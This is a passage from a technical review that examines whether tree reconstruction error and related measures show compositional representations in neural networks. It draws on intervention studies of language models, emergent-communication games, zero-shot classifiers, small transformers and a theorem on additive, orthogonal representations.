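TRE and estimated mutual information can both rise because the representations grow in scale, even if they become no less compositional. Suppose the product code uses $+s$ and $-s$ instead of +1 and −1. Additive composition under ⟨colour, shape⟩ still explains none of the differences, so with squared distance TRE is $s^2$. If $s$ grows from 0.2 to 2, TRE rises from 0.04 to 4. Mutual information is often estimated by sorting the numbers into bins. With bins of width 1, one of them centred on zero, the same growth in $s$ raises the estimate from 0 to 1 bit.

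In the version of the two-by-two table where the model gave different vectors to two pictures of the same object, TRE was 1.25, and the eight pictures had seven distinct vectors, which gives 2.75 bits of mutual information. If the model stops distinguishing between pictures of the same object, TRE falls to 0.25 and mutual information to 2 bits. Compression lowers the error, as Andreas predicted, but the average vector for each object stays the same, so colour and shape combine no more regularly than before.

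We could separate the two explanations by averaging the vectors for each concept at every checkpoint, then computing the share of variance among these averages that the additive fit does not explain. If this share also fell during compression, that would be good evidence that the representations were becoming more compositional.

### Structure that the model doesn't use

Tree reconstruction error is computed only from the vectors a model produces, so a low error does not show whether the model's later layers use the structure in those vectors.

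Suppose a network has to put red squares and blue circles in one bin and red circles and blue squares in another. It represents each object by three numbers. The first is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The third is +0.1 for objects that belong in the first bin and −0.1 for the others. An additive fit reproduces the first two numbers exactly and misses the third, which leaves 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%, of the variance unexplained. But if the next layer reads only the third number, the network's answers depend entirely on that 0.5%. We can still decode colour and shape from the representation, even though the network doesn't use them after this point.

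Soulos and colleagues draw the same distinction for probes, which are classifiers trained to detect some property in a model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but some models still fail at tasks that require it.

To find out what a model uses, we have to change its representations and see how its output changes. One method is to replace each vector with its reconstruction, as in the substitution-accuracy tests on recurrent networks. In the example above, this sets the third number to 0 for every object, so the network does no better than chance, despite the low TRE. McCoy and colleagues have applied this test to large language models.

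In a test on seven language models, researchers trained a separate network to take the vector for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence and write out the preceding words. They then gave the network the reconstruction instead. With a suitable choice of positions, it did about as well as before, and often better on complicated sentences. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, this test only shows what a newly trained network can read from the vector, and the language model may not use the same information.

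They therefore ran a second test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. At all 25 layers, they substituted reconstructions for the vectors representing the part of the input that varied between questions, then had the model generate its answer. Its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task, so these tasks barely depend on whatever the reconstructions miss.

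But the reconstructions in this test had a lot of freedom. Each word's vector was a sum of contributions from that word and all the words before it, and a parser written for each task supplied labels such as "adjective modifying the direct object". McCoy and colleagues reply that extra freedom doesn't guarantee a good fit, as the earlier tests on digits had shown.

They also checked that the method wasn't just storing a separate vector for every combination of symbol and position. For the small networks and the full-stop vectors, they left some combinations out of the fit, such as the letter C in third place, and tested the reconstructions on sequences that contained them. If the vectors for these combinations followed no rule, the best strategy would be to put the leftover letters in the leftover places at random, which is right one time in six when there are three of them. Accuracy was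 well above this level in nearly all cases. (This is held-out reconstruction, since the networks had seen all these combinations in their own training.)

### Editing one part at a time

Replacing the whole vector doesn't test whether the model treats "red" as a separate part. For that, we can make the kind of edit that Soulos and colleagues made to commands. We take the model's own vector for a red square and swap one primitive for another,

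$$f(\text{red square}) - \eta_{\text{red}} + \eta_{\text{blue}},$$

then see whether the model behaves as if the square were blue. The edit depends only on the difference between the vectors for red and blue. The data fix this difference, so it doesn't matter that the primitives themselves are not unique.

An edit keeps whatever the fit missed, while a full replacement removes it. In the network that sorts objects into bins, the edit changes the first number from +1 to −1 but leaves the third at +0.1. The network still puts the object in the first bin, although a blue square belongs in the second. The failed edit shows that the network wasn't using the colour code.

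McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edits to GPT-OSS, and on average the model gave the answer they predicted 90.3% of the time. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved parts without changing them. In a task of putting sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb then had to change from singular to plural.

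McCoy and colleagues could usually change which word was present by editing only the vectors for that word, but they also had to edit the traces it had left in the vectors for other words to change its position. An evaluator who applies TRE to one vector at a time could therefore miss structure that the model spreads across several.

An edit can also change the output for uninteresting reasons, for instance because any large change to a vector disrupts the model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes controls for this in its experiments on pairs of fill-in-the-blank questions that required different concepts. The full edit removed one concept's vector and added the other's, while the controls only removed a vector, only added one, or added a random vector of the same size. A swap counted as clean if the new answer was among the model's ten most likely answers and the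 old one was not. In all five models, the full edit produced more clean swaps than adding or removing alone.

Interventions can also detect parts that a model combines nonlinearly, for which additive TRE might be high. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B assembles words split into two pieces, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". At an early layer, a signal from the first piece reaches the position of the second, and a nonlinear layer then combines the two. When they replaced the signal from "err" with the one from "po", the final vector moved towards the one for "poor". Over many such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between the two words' vectors. Similar swaps had about an eighth of the effect in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

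### Separate steps and separate modules

A model might also "compute with the parts" in the sense of solving a problem step by step. Additive structure is not good evidence of this, and in one study it was evidence against it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. For each task, they fitted a single vector that should give the answer's vector when added to the input's vector. They also translated the models' internal vectors into words at each layer to see whether the intermediate answer appeared.

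Across tasks, the better the single vector worked, the weaker the signs of an intermediate answer were ($r^2 = 0.65$ for Llama 3 3B). The English opposite appeared first when the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but the director's name didn't appear when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, even when the answer was correct. A simple vector sum may therefore work well because the model has learned a direct route from question to answer.

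The method may have missed some intermediate answers, and the relationship was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$) with a different way of translating the vectors. An intervention supports the distinction, at least for the tasks with opposites. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a vector from the model while it was finding the German for one word's opposite, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish for another word's opposite. This made the Spanish for the first word's opposite more likely, so the inserted vector must have carried that opposite in a form the model could use.

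We can also look for parts in a network's weights. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, define *structural compositionality* as the extent to which a network splits a task into subroutines and handles each with a separate group of weights. In one task, a network had to find the odd one out of four pictures. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. Lepori and colleagues searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching", then removed those weights from the network. If the network has separate modules, it should then fail to detect "inside" but still detect "touching".

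Most of the image and language networks they tested showed this pattern to some degree. Exceptions included a network that seemed to detect contact with a compact module but spread the counting of shapes across many weights. Three of the results were no different from those for networks with random weights. The search finds only subroutines that the researchers specify in advance, so it depends on their analysis of the task much as TRE depends on the derivations. But the two methods test different things, because a network could detect "inside" and "touching" with separate modules and then combine the results in a way that addition fits badly.

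Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, used a different intervention. At various layers of eight language models, they merged the token vectors of each word or phrase into one vector. If the model had already composed the phrase by that layer and needed nothing else from its tokens, merging should do little harm. Performance fell substantially, especially when they merged in the early and middle layers. They conclude that models compose meaning gradually across many layers. Some of the drop may have come from giving the later layers a kind of input they had never received in training, so its size isn't a direct measure of how much composition remained to be done.

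### Models that answer badly despite readable structure

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared what researchers can read from a model's vectors with how well the model answers questions. They didn't compute TRE, but they studied the same gap between structure and use. They tested four families of open models from 2023 and 2024, each with a basic version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger version.

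One dataset, AddOne, tests whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply "The thief was arrested". These are the models' scores when Dhar and colleagues asked them directly (weighted F1, where 100 is perfect):

| Family | Basic | Instruction-trained | Larger |
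|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 77.97 | 18.01 | 78.49 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 | 75.36 | 54.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 | 20.87 | 12.62 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.49 | 29.61 | 59.76 |

The models' scores vary widely, but linear classifiers that Dhar and colleagues trained to predict the right answer from the models' internal vectors consistently beat chance, with fairly stable results across all three versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it to answer correctly.

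Much of the variation in scores may come from which answer a model gives by default when prompted, rather than from how well it handles adjectives. Three models scored exactly 78.49, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if that answer were correct for about 85% of the items. On a second dataset, PLANE, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score for a constant answer when the two answers are equally common.

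The comparison also favours the classifiers, which learned from labelled examples while the models answered from a prompt. A classifier may have learned to combine information about the adjective and the noun that the model never combines. Its success shows that the vectors contain enough information to answer many of the questions, but not that the model has computed the answers. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link between the internal structure and the models' answers, and suggest testing for one with interventions.

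## Whether low error goes with generalization to new combinations

Researchers look for compositional representations largely because they expect models with them to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Andreas used TRE to test this in a communication game, and others have tested it in image classifiers and small transformers. The results are hard to compare because "generalization" can mean generalization by the model, by a learner that uses its representations, or by the fitted reconstruction.

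### Three meanings of generalization

Suppose a speaker and a listener train on a blue square, a blue triangle and a green square, and we then show the speaker a green triangle. If the speaker's message leads the listener to the green triangle, the *model* has generalized compositionally in the sense used so far. Both networks have to handle something new, so we can't tell from a failure whether the speaker sent a bad message or the listener misread a good one.

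We can test the listener alone by writing the messages ourselves. A listener learns that xxaa means a blue square, xxbb a blue triangle and yyaa a green square, and we check whether it understands yybb. If it does, a listener can generalize with this code. Korbak and colleagues' generalisation score came from this kind of test. Another example is the accuracy of a classifier trained on a finished network's vectors and tested on other combinations. The green triangle is new to the classifier, but the network may have seen many green triangles in training.

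Held-out reconstruction tests only the fitted primitives, and the model may have trained on every combination. A model can also generalize even when reconstruction fails, if its representations follow a rule that our composition function can't express.

### A hundred pairs of agents

The speaker in Andreas's game sees two objects, each with two attributes such as a colour and a shape, and sends a four-letter message. The listener then names the attributes of both objects. The two networks receive a reward of 1 if all the attributes are right and a fraction of that if only some are. Andreas trained 100 speaker–listener pairs from random starting weights, for 500 steps each. In every run, a third of the possible pairs of objects never appeared in training.

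TRE here is the version with linear composition and $\ell_1$ distance, in which one wrong letter adds 2 to the error. The table shows how TRE correlated with the gap between training and held-out reward, and with the reward itself:

| | All 100 runs | Runs with held-out reward above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TRE and the train–test gap | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| TRE and reward | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Reward fell less on new pairs of objects when codes had a lower TRE, as researchers had expected. But reward was also lower overall with these codes, so a low TRE more often indicated poor communication than good.

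Andreas attributes this mostly to trivial strategies, such as sending the same message for everything. The listener then guesses about equally badly on old and new objects, so the gap is close to zero, as is TRE. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of generalization.

Such speakers can't explain the correlations among the successful runs, but a milder version of the same problem could. (The reported p-values imply that about a third of the runs were successful by this standard.) Suppose a speaker sends one letter for the first object's colour and one for its shape, then always ends the message with aa. Linear composition can fit this code exactly, so TRE is zero. The listener gets the first object right and guesses the second. It does equally well on new pairs, as long as it has met each first object in some other pair. With partial credit, such agents could score above 0.5, even though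 they never describe a combination of two objects.

To find out whether compositional codes generalize better, we would have to compare runs that did equally well in training, or whose messages carried the same amount of information about the objects. The published correlations don't control for either difference.

### Two codes that generalize equally well

Andreas also searched the runs for codes with similar rewards but different errors, and found this pair:

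| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| Training reward | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Held-out reward | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Code B has some structure. When the first object is a red square, the message is jbjj if the second is a blue triangle or a blue star, and jbbb if it is a blue circle or a blue square. The letters jb seem to stand for the red square, and the other two letters narrow down the second object. Code A is less regular, and it also uses the same message for different inputs, such as oopp for a red circle with either a blue circle or a blue square.

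Andreas concludes that a low TRE is not necessary for good generalization. Two of the codes have almost identical gaps between training and held-out reward, at 0.17 and 0.16, although their TREs differ by 1.34. Andreas went looking for such a pair, but one is enough to refute the claim that a less compositional code must generalize worse.

The example doesn't show that agents can generalize *well* without a compositional code. A held-out reward of 0.6 is mediocre, given that the reward includes partial credit. Code B also isn't very compositional in absolute terms, since its error of 2.96 is equivalent to about one and a half wrong letters out of four, compared with just over two for code A. Agents with a held-out reward near 1 might all have low errors. If some of them had high errors, their codes might still follow a rule that linear composition can't capture, such as modular arithmetic.

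Two studies from 2020 reached similar conclusions with other measures. Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation between how compositional the agents' codes were and how well the agents handled new combinations, though new agents learned the more compositional codes more easily. Kharitonov and Baroni, who devised the entangled code, found that codes without a symbol for each attribute could do as well as or better than codes with one, depending on the task. We should expect this if, for example, the listener has to report the sum of two numbers and the code already contains the sum.

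### Recognising unfamiliar birds

In zero-shot classification, a model trained on some bird species has to recognise others from lists of attributes, such as wing colour and shape. A new species is roughly a new combination of familiar attributes. If the model's vector for a picture is close to a sum of attribute vectors, matching the picture with the right list should be easier.

Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and Compositionality in Zero-Shot Learning*, tested this on pictures of birds (the CUB dataset), animals (AwA2) and scenes (SUN). Most earlier studies had used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that might already contain the test classes. Sylvain and colleagues trained every encoder from scratch on the training classes only, so the encoder had never seen the test classes. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network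 to place pictures and attribute lists in a common space, where each picture gets the label of the nearest list.

They computed additive TRE with cosine distance, using the attributes of each class as primitives. They divided this error by the error for randomly assigned attributes, because some encoders produce vectors that are easy to fit under any labels. A *TRE ratio* below 1 means the real attributes fit better than random ones. The ratio serves the same purpose as a permuted baseline, but the random attributes may differ from the real ones in how often they occur and in which combinations.

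Across encoders, the ratio had a correlation with accuracy of −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes, so encoders with lower ratios tended to do better. These are the results for four of the encoders (accuracy in percent):

| Encoder | Birds: ratio | Accuracy | Animals: ratio | Accuracy | Scenes: ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 0.761 | 27.44 | 0.880 | 45.94 | 0.850 | 32.20 |
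| Deep InfoMax | 0.771 | 24.42 | 1.211 | 39.63 | 1.132 | 33.69 |
| VAE | 1.062 | 12.13 | 1.395 | 30.02 | 1.005 | 15.14 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.011 | 9.12 | 0.886 | 31.94 | 0.963 | 18.55 |

Deep InfoMax trains the vector for a whole picture to share information with the vectors for its patches. The VAE and the adversarial autoencoder learn to reconstruct pictures from vectors. For scenes, the Deep InfoMax encoder had a worse ratio than the VAE but more than twice its accuracy. For animals, the classifier and the adversarial autoencoder had almost the same ratio, but the classifier's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher.

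Even the correlation of −0.90 for birds comes mostly from a difference between two groups. The 18 encoders trained to reconstruct pictures all had ratios above 0.97 and accuracies below 16%, while the other 24 had ratios below 0.92 and accuracies above 23%. Within the second group the relationship is much weaker. For the 12 classifiers and Deep InfoMax encoders, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about +0.2, so a lower ratio didn't go with higher accuracy among them. Encoders that reconstruct pictures have to represent the background and other details unrelated to species, which could raise their ratios and lower their accuracy without one causing the other.

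Two of the datasets also barely constrain the additive fit. All the pictures in a class share its list of attributes, so there is only one reconstruction per class. The bird data have 312 attributes but only 150 training classes, and the animal data have 85 attributes and 40 training classes. With more attribute vectors to fit than classes, addition can normally match the average vector of every training class, even if those averages follow no rule. Any remaining error on the training classes then comes from differences between pictures of the same class. Only the scene dataset, with 102 attributes and 645 training classes, constrains the fit much, and the correlation was weakest there. Sylvain and colleagues instead explain this by noting that the scene attributes are averages over a class, so a given picture may not show them.

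Finally, the two measures overlap. A picture gets the right label if its vector lies close to a point computed from its attributes, and TRE also measures how well attributes predict vectors. We should therefore expect some correlation for this kind of classifier, but the correlation might not hold for a model that uses its representations in another way.

### Homomorphism error in small transformers

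In *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models*, An and Du (2026) propose a measure closely related to TRE. They use the network's own vectors for the parts, as Liu and Neubig did, and train an operator to combine them. For a modifier such as "twice", the operator has to predict the vector for "jump twice" from the vector for "jump". For a connector such as "and", it has to predict the vector for the joined command from the vectors for the two separate commands. The *homomorphism error* is the mean squared difference between the predicted and target vectors, averaged over linear, bilinear and neural-network operators.

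They trained small transformers from scratch on commands similar to those in SCAN and tested them on combinations absent from the training data, so the model itself had to generalize. In the main experiment, they inserted up to 15 random tokens into the training commands but left the test commands clean. As they added more tokens, accuracy on new combinations fell from about 47% to 42%, while the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the averages at each noise level accounts for 73% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.73$). The error for connectors hardly changed.

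This result is weaker than the $R^2$ suggests. Accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and the noise may have affected accuracy and homomorphism error separately. Among models with the same amount of noise, the error might not predict accuracy. The other experiments do little to settle this. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had almost no effect on either quantity. Models trained only on commands with one action had lower accuracy and higher error than models trained on commands with two or more, but the one-action commands also contained no connectors.

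The absolute error values are also hard to interpret. Four-layer models trained on two-action commands without noise had an error of about 0.002 in the noise experiment, but between 0.005 and 0.007 in the experiment on training coverage. This difference is up to half as large as the whole effect of noise. Without a measure of the vectors' scale, we also can't tell whether noise made composition less regular or just made the vectors larger.

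A second experiment kept An and Du's noise setup but changed the error directly, by penalizing half of the models during training for high homomorphism error on modifiers. The penalty lowered the error for modifiers and, less directly, for connectors. It also raised accuracy on new combinations (p = 0.023 in a paired test over random seeds).

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the models in each comparison differed only in the penalty. But there were only five seeds, and we can infer from the p-value that the improvement was fairly consistent, not that it was large. Many penalties unrelated to composition also improve generalization, by discouraging complicated solutions. A good control would be to penalize the error on shuffled pairs, so that the operator had to turn "jump" into "walk twice", for example. If this helped as much, we couldn't credit the improvement to a more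 compositional representation.

A measure of this kind tests the network only if the target vector is computed separately from the vectors the operator receives, for example by running the network on the whole command when the inputs came from running it on the parts. If the target is just the average of the input vectors, as with mean pooling, a linear operator can reach zero error for any network. Penalizing that error could still change the network, for instance by shrinking its vectors, but it wouldn't make the network more compositional.

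### A proof that generalization requires additive vectors

The experiments so far start with a measure of compositionality and ask whether it predicts generalization. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the other end. They assume that generalization succeeds and prove what the vectors must then be like. Their theorem concerns a fixed network and linear classifiers trained on its vectors, and it has four premises:

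1. There are $k$ attributes with two values each, and every one of the $2^k$ combinations has a single vector.
2. For each attribute, a linear classifier learns from some of the combinations by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.
3. The classifiers get every attribute of every combination right, whichever permitted training set they receive. The permitted sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations ($2^{k-1} + 1$), or all those that consist of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single attribute.
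4. All the permitted training sets lead to classifiers that give the same probabilities for every input. Uselis and colleagues call this *stability*.

It follows that each vector is a sum of one vector per attribute value, so additive TRE is exactly zero. The theorem also implies that the directions for different attributes are at right angles, so changing an object's colour moves its vector perpendicular to the direction it moves when the shape changes. Conversely, if the vectors have both properties, the classifiers generalize in this sense.

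The proof uses the known result that, when a linear classifier can separate two groups perfectly, gradient descent moves its boundary towards the one with the largest possible margin. That boundary is as far as possible from the nearest point on each side. In a training set with one blue object and several red ones, the blue object is the only one on its side, so it must lie exactly at the margin. Every blue object is the only blue one in some permitted training set, and every red object is the only red one in another. By stability the boundary is the same for all these training sets, so all the blue objects are equally far from it on one side and all the red objects are equally far from it on the other.

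The boundary must also lie halfway between the single blue object and the nearest point among the red ones (or among mixtures of them). Uselis and colleagues show that this nearest point must be the red object that matches the blue one in every other attribute. Changing blue to red therefore always adds the same vector, perpendicular to the colour boundary, which makes the representation additive. Changing an object's shape doesn't alter its distance from the colour boundary, so the shape direction is parallel to that boundary and perpendicular to the colour direction.

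### What each premise contributes

With two attributes, both kinds of permitted training set consist of three of the four combinations. We can therefore test the theorem on small tables of vectors like those used earlier:

| | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 2) | (7, 2) |
| Uneven | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |

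The upright vectors have both properties. Whichever object we leave out, the colour classifier puts its boundary where the first number is 2, and it classifies the missing object correctly.

The slanted vectors are additive, because changing a square to a circle always adds (3, 2), so TRE is zero. Suppose we leave the blue circle out of training. The only remaining blue object is at (0, 0) and the nearest red one is at (4, 0), so the classifier again puts its boundary where the first number is 2. The blue circle's first number is 3, so it is classified as red. A TRE of zero is therefore not sufficient for generalization, even with a linear classifier and just two attributes, because TRE doesn't measure angles.

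The uneven vectors are not additive, and the best additive fit misses every object by 0.25. The classifiers still get the missing object's colour and shape right in all four cases. Only the fourth premise, stability, fails, because the colour boundary lies at 2 when we leave out the red circle and at 2.5 when we leave out the red square. Correct answers on every new combination therefore don't require a TRE of exactly zero. The exact result depends on the much stronger requirement that retraining on a different set of combinations never changes any probability. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization and suggest relaxing it in future work.

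This is also why the theorem doesn't contradict Andreas's result. Andreas's listeners were recurrent networks that read discrete messages. They learned from one training set each and were far from perfect on new pairs of objects. If a listener with a linear last layer met all the premises, the theorem would apply to the vectors that enter that layer. The message could still be irregular, because the earlier layers could translate it into additive vectors.

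### Pretrained vision models

Uselis and colleagues then checked how close existing models come to the ideal. They tested vision models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match pictures with text, and from the DINO family, which learns from pictures alone. The main tests used three datasets of systematically varied pictures, including dSprites, which varies shape, size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

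For each attribute value, they averaged the centred vectors of all pictures with that value. When every combination occurs equally often, this gives the same reconstructions as additive least squares. Their score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance that the sums of these averages explain, so it equals one minus the normalised squared TRE. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Additive structure is clearly present, but roughly half of the variance remains unexplained, whereas the theorem's ideal would leave none.

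To measure generalization, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on all three datasets, and a CLIP-type model with random weights did badly on both measures. The relationship held when they used much smaller or larger training sets, and when they used CLIP's own text vectors, such as the one for "a photo of a cat", instead of trained classifiers.

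The combinations were new to the classifiers, but the vision models processed pictures of all of them, and their pretraining data may have included similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier generalizes better when the vectors are more additive, but not how a vision model's representations would change if its training data had lacked these combinations. Uselis and colleagues list the fixed network as a limitation of the theory for much the same reason.

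The scores also depend partly on the classifiers. To exclude variation unrelated to the labelled attributes, the researchers computed $R^2$ only in the directions that the trained classifiers use, after rescaling so that no direction dominated. If a colour classifier's output depends only on colour, the vectors are automatically additive along its direction, and the classifier is also likely to be accurate on new combinations. This may explain some of the correlation.

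The angles between directions for different attributes separately support the theory, which predicts right angles. Uselis and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these directions, which is 0 at a right angle. It averaged between 0.09 and 0.12 in the pretrained models and 0.32 in the model with random weights. Training therefore seems to move the directions towards right angles, although we can't tell from this whether better generalization is the cause.

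These classifiers only have to read attributes from a vector. For models that have to draw new combinations, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang et al., 2025) found that an abstract representation that separates the factors of a picture was not enough. The models composed new combinations well, and from little data, when the architecture or the training data forced them to turn each factor into pixels. TRE for the abstract representation could be low whether or not a model had learned to do this.
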